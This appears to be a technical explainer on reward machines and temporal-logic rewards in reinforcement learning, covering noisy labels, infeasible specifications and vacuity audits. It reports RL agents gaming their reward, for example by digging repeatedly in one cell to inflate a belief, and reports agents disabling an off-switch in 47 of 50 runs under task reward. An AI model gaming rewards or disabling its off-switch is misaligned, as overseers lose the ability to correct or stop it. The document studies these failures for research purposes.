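When hazards are rare, most alarms are false, even with a good sensor. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sensor that detects coffee machines, which occupy 2 of the 108 cells in an office grid. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. When it detects a machine, the probability that one is there is only 65%. For a hazard present in one step out of 1,000, a sensor with the same accuracy would be right in only 9% of its alarms.

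A program that accepts an alarm only if it is more likely true than false would therefore ignore every alarm about this hazard. Parac and colleagues observed the same effect in an experiment with sensors whose detections were right 80% of the time. The agent learned well with a threshold of 0.7, but at 0.9 the program rejected every detection and learning failed.

The alternative is to keep a probability for each automaton state. For G safe, let b be the current probability that the automaton should be in "violated", and p the probability that the present step is unsafe. The update is

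b ← b + (1 − b)p.

Because the sink has no exit, b can never fall. With the 99% sensor and the rare hazard, each alarm has p = 0.09, so b passes one half at the eighth alarm. A robot that is always safe reaches its eighth alarm after about 800 steps on average. The program by Parac and colleagues ends an episode when the total belief in the two final states, success and failure, reaches 0.5, so it would end this robot's episode early.

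In their tests with several noisy sensors, an agent with a correct, handwritten automaton did worse than one that had learned its automaton from noisy data. In the handwritten automaton, small chances of a false "task completed" added up faster and could end episodes too early.

Prob-IRM learns both the automaton and the policy from noisy labels. In most tests it did about as well as an agent with a handwritten automaton. ISA, the method from *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata*, assumes every label is correct and did much worse with noise. When detections were right 80% of the time, Prob-IRM could learn to visit three places in order, but its performance dropped at four and collapsed at five. It also assumes that the agent is told with certainty when an episode has ended in failure, for example by a human supervisor, so it can handle noise in other labels but not undetected failures.

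### When the same error repeats

The update for b treats each label as independent evidence, although a camera that mistakes a shadow for a hole will probably do so again at the next step. If the camera gives the shadow a 5% chance of being a hole, the update gives a robot parked there for 14 steps a more than 50% chance of having fallen.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem with a robot that digs for gold. The robot believes that a cell contains gold with probability 0.3. After a second dig in the same cell, the update raises the probability of having found gold to 0.51, and after k digs to 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The true probability stays at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or does not. In the experiment, the agent learned to dig repeatedly in one cell to raise this number.

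They compared the update with two other ways of tracking the automaton state. One keeps only its best guess. The other predicts the state directly from the history of observations, so it can allow for errors that repeat. This predictor was a simple rule for the gold-digging robot, counting only the first dig in each cell, and a trained neural network in three larger environments.

In one test, a car had to fetch a package and return without running a red light. Its camera faced forwards, so it could not see the light when reversing into the intersection. The agent that used a single best guess often reversed through the red light to save time. In all four environments, agents that predicted the automaton state from the history performed almost as well as agents with the true labels. An agent with memory but no automaton made little progress in any of them.

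Li and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour in each of the three larger environments, labelled with the true automaton states. They warn that the network may be inaccurate for transitions that seldom appear in the data. Designers want entry into the unsafe sink to be rare, and collecting more examples of it means causing more violations. Using a general-purpose model might avoid some of these violations. In the traffic-light test, GPT-4o labelled images almost as well as a network trained for the purpose, although it was used only with the two simpler ways of tracking the state.

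### When no policy can satisfy the formula

Correct labels don't help if the environment makes success impossible. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022) calls a task infeasible if every policy has probability 0 of satisfying it. The robot's task is still feasible by this definition when the long route is closed, because the short route succeeds nine times in ten.

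G safe ∧ F goal is infeasible if, for example, a wall surrounds the goal. No policy then earns a reward for reaching an accepting state, and the robot learns from a sink penalty only to stay safe, which it can do by waiting forever. The formula is also infeasible if every action carries at least some fixed risk. Policies with risks of 0.001 and 0.01 per step both have a violation probability of 1, even though the first is ten times safer per step. With a time limit of 100 steps, the difference is visible because their violation probabilities are 9.5% and 63%.

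Minimal-violation methods penalize violations of the formula. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020) and *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021) introduce a "relaxed product" that assigns each transition a violation cost. In the ordinary product, the label determines the automaton's next state. In Cai and colleagues' relaxed product, the automaton may move to any state that some label would allow, and the violation cost is the number of propositions in the real label that would have to change to allow that move.

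Applied to the three-state automaton, this gives the following costs for a robot in "waiting":

| Real label | Next automaton state | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| {safe} | waiting | 0 |
| {safe} | goal seen, without a real visit | 1 |
| { } | waiting, despite the violation | 1 |
| { } | goal seen, despite the violation and without a visit | 2 |
| { } | violated | 0 |

Entering "violated" has zero cost, but the run can then never be accepted. The method searches for the accepted run with the lowest total cost, so it avoids the sink and incurs the cost of the violation instead. These costs make one unsafe step exactly as bad as never reaching the goal. They also make falling down the stairs as bad as putting a wheel in the flower bed, because each changes one proposition.

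The robot can also recover from a violation. If it falls, receives a penalty of 1 and later reaches the goal, its run is accepted even though it broke G safe. To know whether the robot stayed safe, a designer needs a second, strict automaton for the safety rule.

In their experiments, Cai and colleagues do not accept less safety in exchange for progress on the task. A path planner considers only routes on a map that avoid obstacles and selects the one with the lowest violation cost, choosing the shortest if several tie. The program then splits the route into short tasks and trains a policy for each, with a negative reward for every collision. In one simulation, a car had to repeatedly visit three regions and return to its start, but obstacles surrounded the second region. The planned route skipped that region and obeyed the rule against collisions. Once the blocking obstacles were removed,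 the same method satisfied the whole formula. The method can work without the robot's equations of motion, but the planner needs the obstacles' locations.

Repeated failure in training doesn't prove that a task is infeasible. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, trained agents in two grid worlds adapted from the shielding work by Alshiekh and colleagues. With the ordinary task reward, or with a reward only for satisfying the formula, none of the 28 runs in one world or the 11 in the other produced a satisfying policy, even in checks with a million episodes or more. With potential-based shaping added to the formula-only reward, every run produced a satisfying policy.

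### A clause can hold without doing any work

The main subject of Bacchiani's paper is what can be concluded when training does succeed. A clause is vacuous in a run if the run would satisfy the formula without relying on it. Bacchiani's example is FrozenLake, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, with the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The last clause requires the agent to visit a "reset" cell at some point after entering an "act" cell. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and avoid the holes. One passes through "act" and then "reset". The other never enters "act", so it satisfies the clause automatically. Both paths have the same return and a satisfaction probability of 1.

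To tell the two paths apart, Bacchiani replaces "reset" with "false", which turns the last clause into G ¬act. The path through "act" fails this stricter formula, so it needed the reset to satisfy the original, while the other path satisfies both. The vacuity score of a policy is the share of its successful runs that still satisfy the stricter formula.

A high score may be unavoidable in a given environment, so Bacchiani also calculates the environmental floor, the lowest vacuity score that any policy with a sufficiently high satisfaction probability can have. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, because the path through "act" exists. A score of 1 there is therefore due to what the agent happened to learn, not to a restriction in the map.

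The score is no use for G ¬hole itself, because making this clause stricter in the same way produces a formula that no run can satisfy. Every successful run would then count as relying on the clause, even on a map without holes. Bacchiani uses such "root-necessary" parts of a formula only as sanity checks. For an unsafe sink, it is more useful to ask whether the clause changed what the agent learned.

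The audit compared the same three reward schemes in several environments:

| Environment | Clause | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | reset after "act" | role depends on the reward scheme, despite equal success |
| Taxi | return after a maintenance warning | every learned policy avoids the warning |
| OfficeWorld | never touch a decoration | every policy takes a detour that costs nothing |
| OfficeWorld | coffee and mail in either order | each order unused in about half the policies, under all schemes |
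| Water tank | keep each valve setting long enough | always exercised under both formula-based rewards |
| Safe Interruptibility | never disable the off-switch | broken in 47 of 50 runs with the task reward, in none with the others |

In FrozenLake, vacuity scores were on average 0.24 higher than those of comparable policies when the agent was rewarded only for satisfaction, and 0.17 lower with shaping. Both rewards have the same optimal policies, so the difference comes from which of these policies the agent tends to find. Bacchiani found such an effect between equally successful policies only in this environment.

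### Removing the clause and training again

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, training again and comparing the policies can fail to reveal the clause's influence. Suppose the agent receives an undiscounted reward at the end of an episode if the run satisfies the formula. A policy that satisfies the original formula with certainty also satisfies any weaker formula with certainty, so it is optimal in both experiments. The same holds with potential-based shaping.

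For the robot with two routes, removing G safe leaves F goal. The long route still always succeeds and the short one succeeds only nine times in ten, so the robot should learn the long route with or without the safety clause. If the pit were a flower bed that the robot could cross unharmed, both routes would be optimal for F goal. A robot trained without the clause might still happen to take the long route, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the clause makes no difference.

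Bacchiani adds that two policies may also differ by chance, if the agent happened to pick different optimal policies. This is a fair warning about a single pair of training runs. A consistent difference across many runs would still be an effect of the changed reward, so the theorem is a stronger argument against concluding that a clause had no influence.

Bacchiani examined, without training any agents, how often weakening is unsuitable in 173 published specifications, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines. They contain 4,526 places where one could weaken a formula. In 3,482 of them, the change collided with a change elsewhere in the formula, 1,297 were root-necessary, and some had both problems. Only 631, or 14%, passed these checks. In Bacchiani's own benchmarks, no weakening gave a valid test.

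A valid comparison uses objectives that can't share an optimal policy. Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit the "act" cell in FrozenLake and 50 to avoid it. Both groups could earn the same task return. The cells they visited differed by 0.618 on a statistical scale where chance differences rarely exceeded 0.026, which confirms that the method can detect an influence on training. But the two groups had opposite instructions, so the result doesn't measure the influence of the reset clause or of an unsafe sink.

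A test of the sink signal could apply the same principle:

1. Choose an environment in which the best policy with the signal differs from the best policy without it. For the robot with two routes and γ = 0.95, a sink penalty of 3 is enough to make the long route best instead of the short one. With γ = 0.99, the long route is best either way, so the test would be invalid.
2. Train many agents with and without the signal, and keep the resets, shaping and everything else the same.
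3. Count violations during and after training with a separate automaton that reads the true labels. Compare the difference between the groups with the variation within each group.
4. Test the final policies beside the hazard or with the easy detour blocked, so that they can't succeed merely by never encountering it.

Bacchiani could calculate the best policies exactly because the environments were small, the episodes had a fixed length and there was no discounting. For a robot controlled by a neural network, the first step would rely on estimates.
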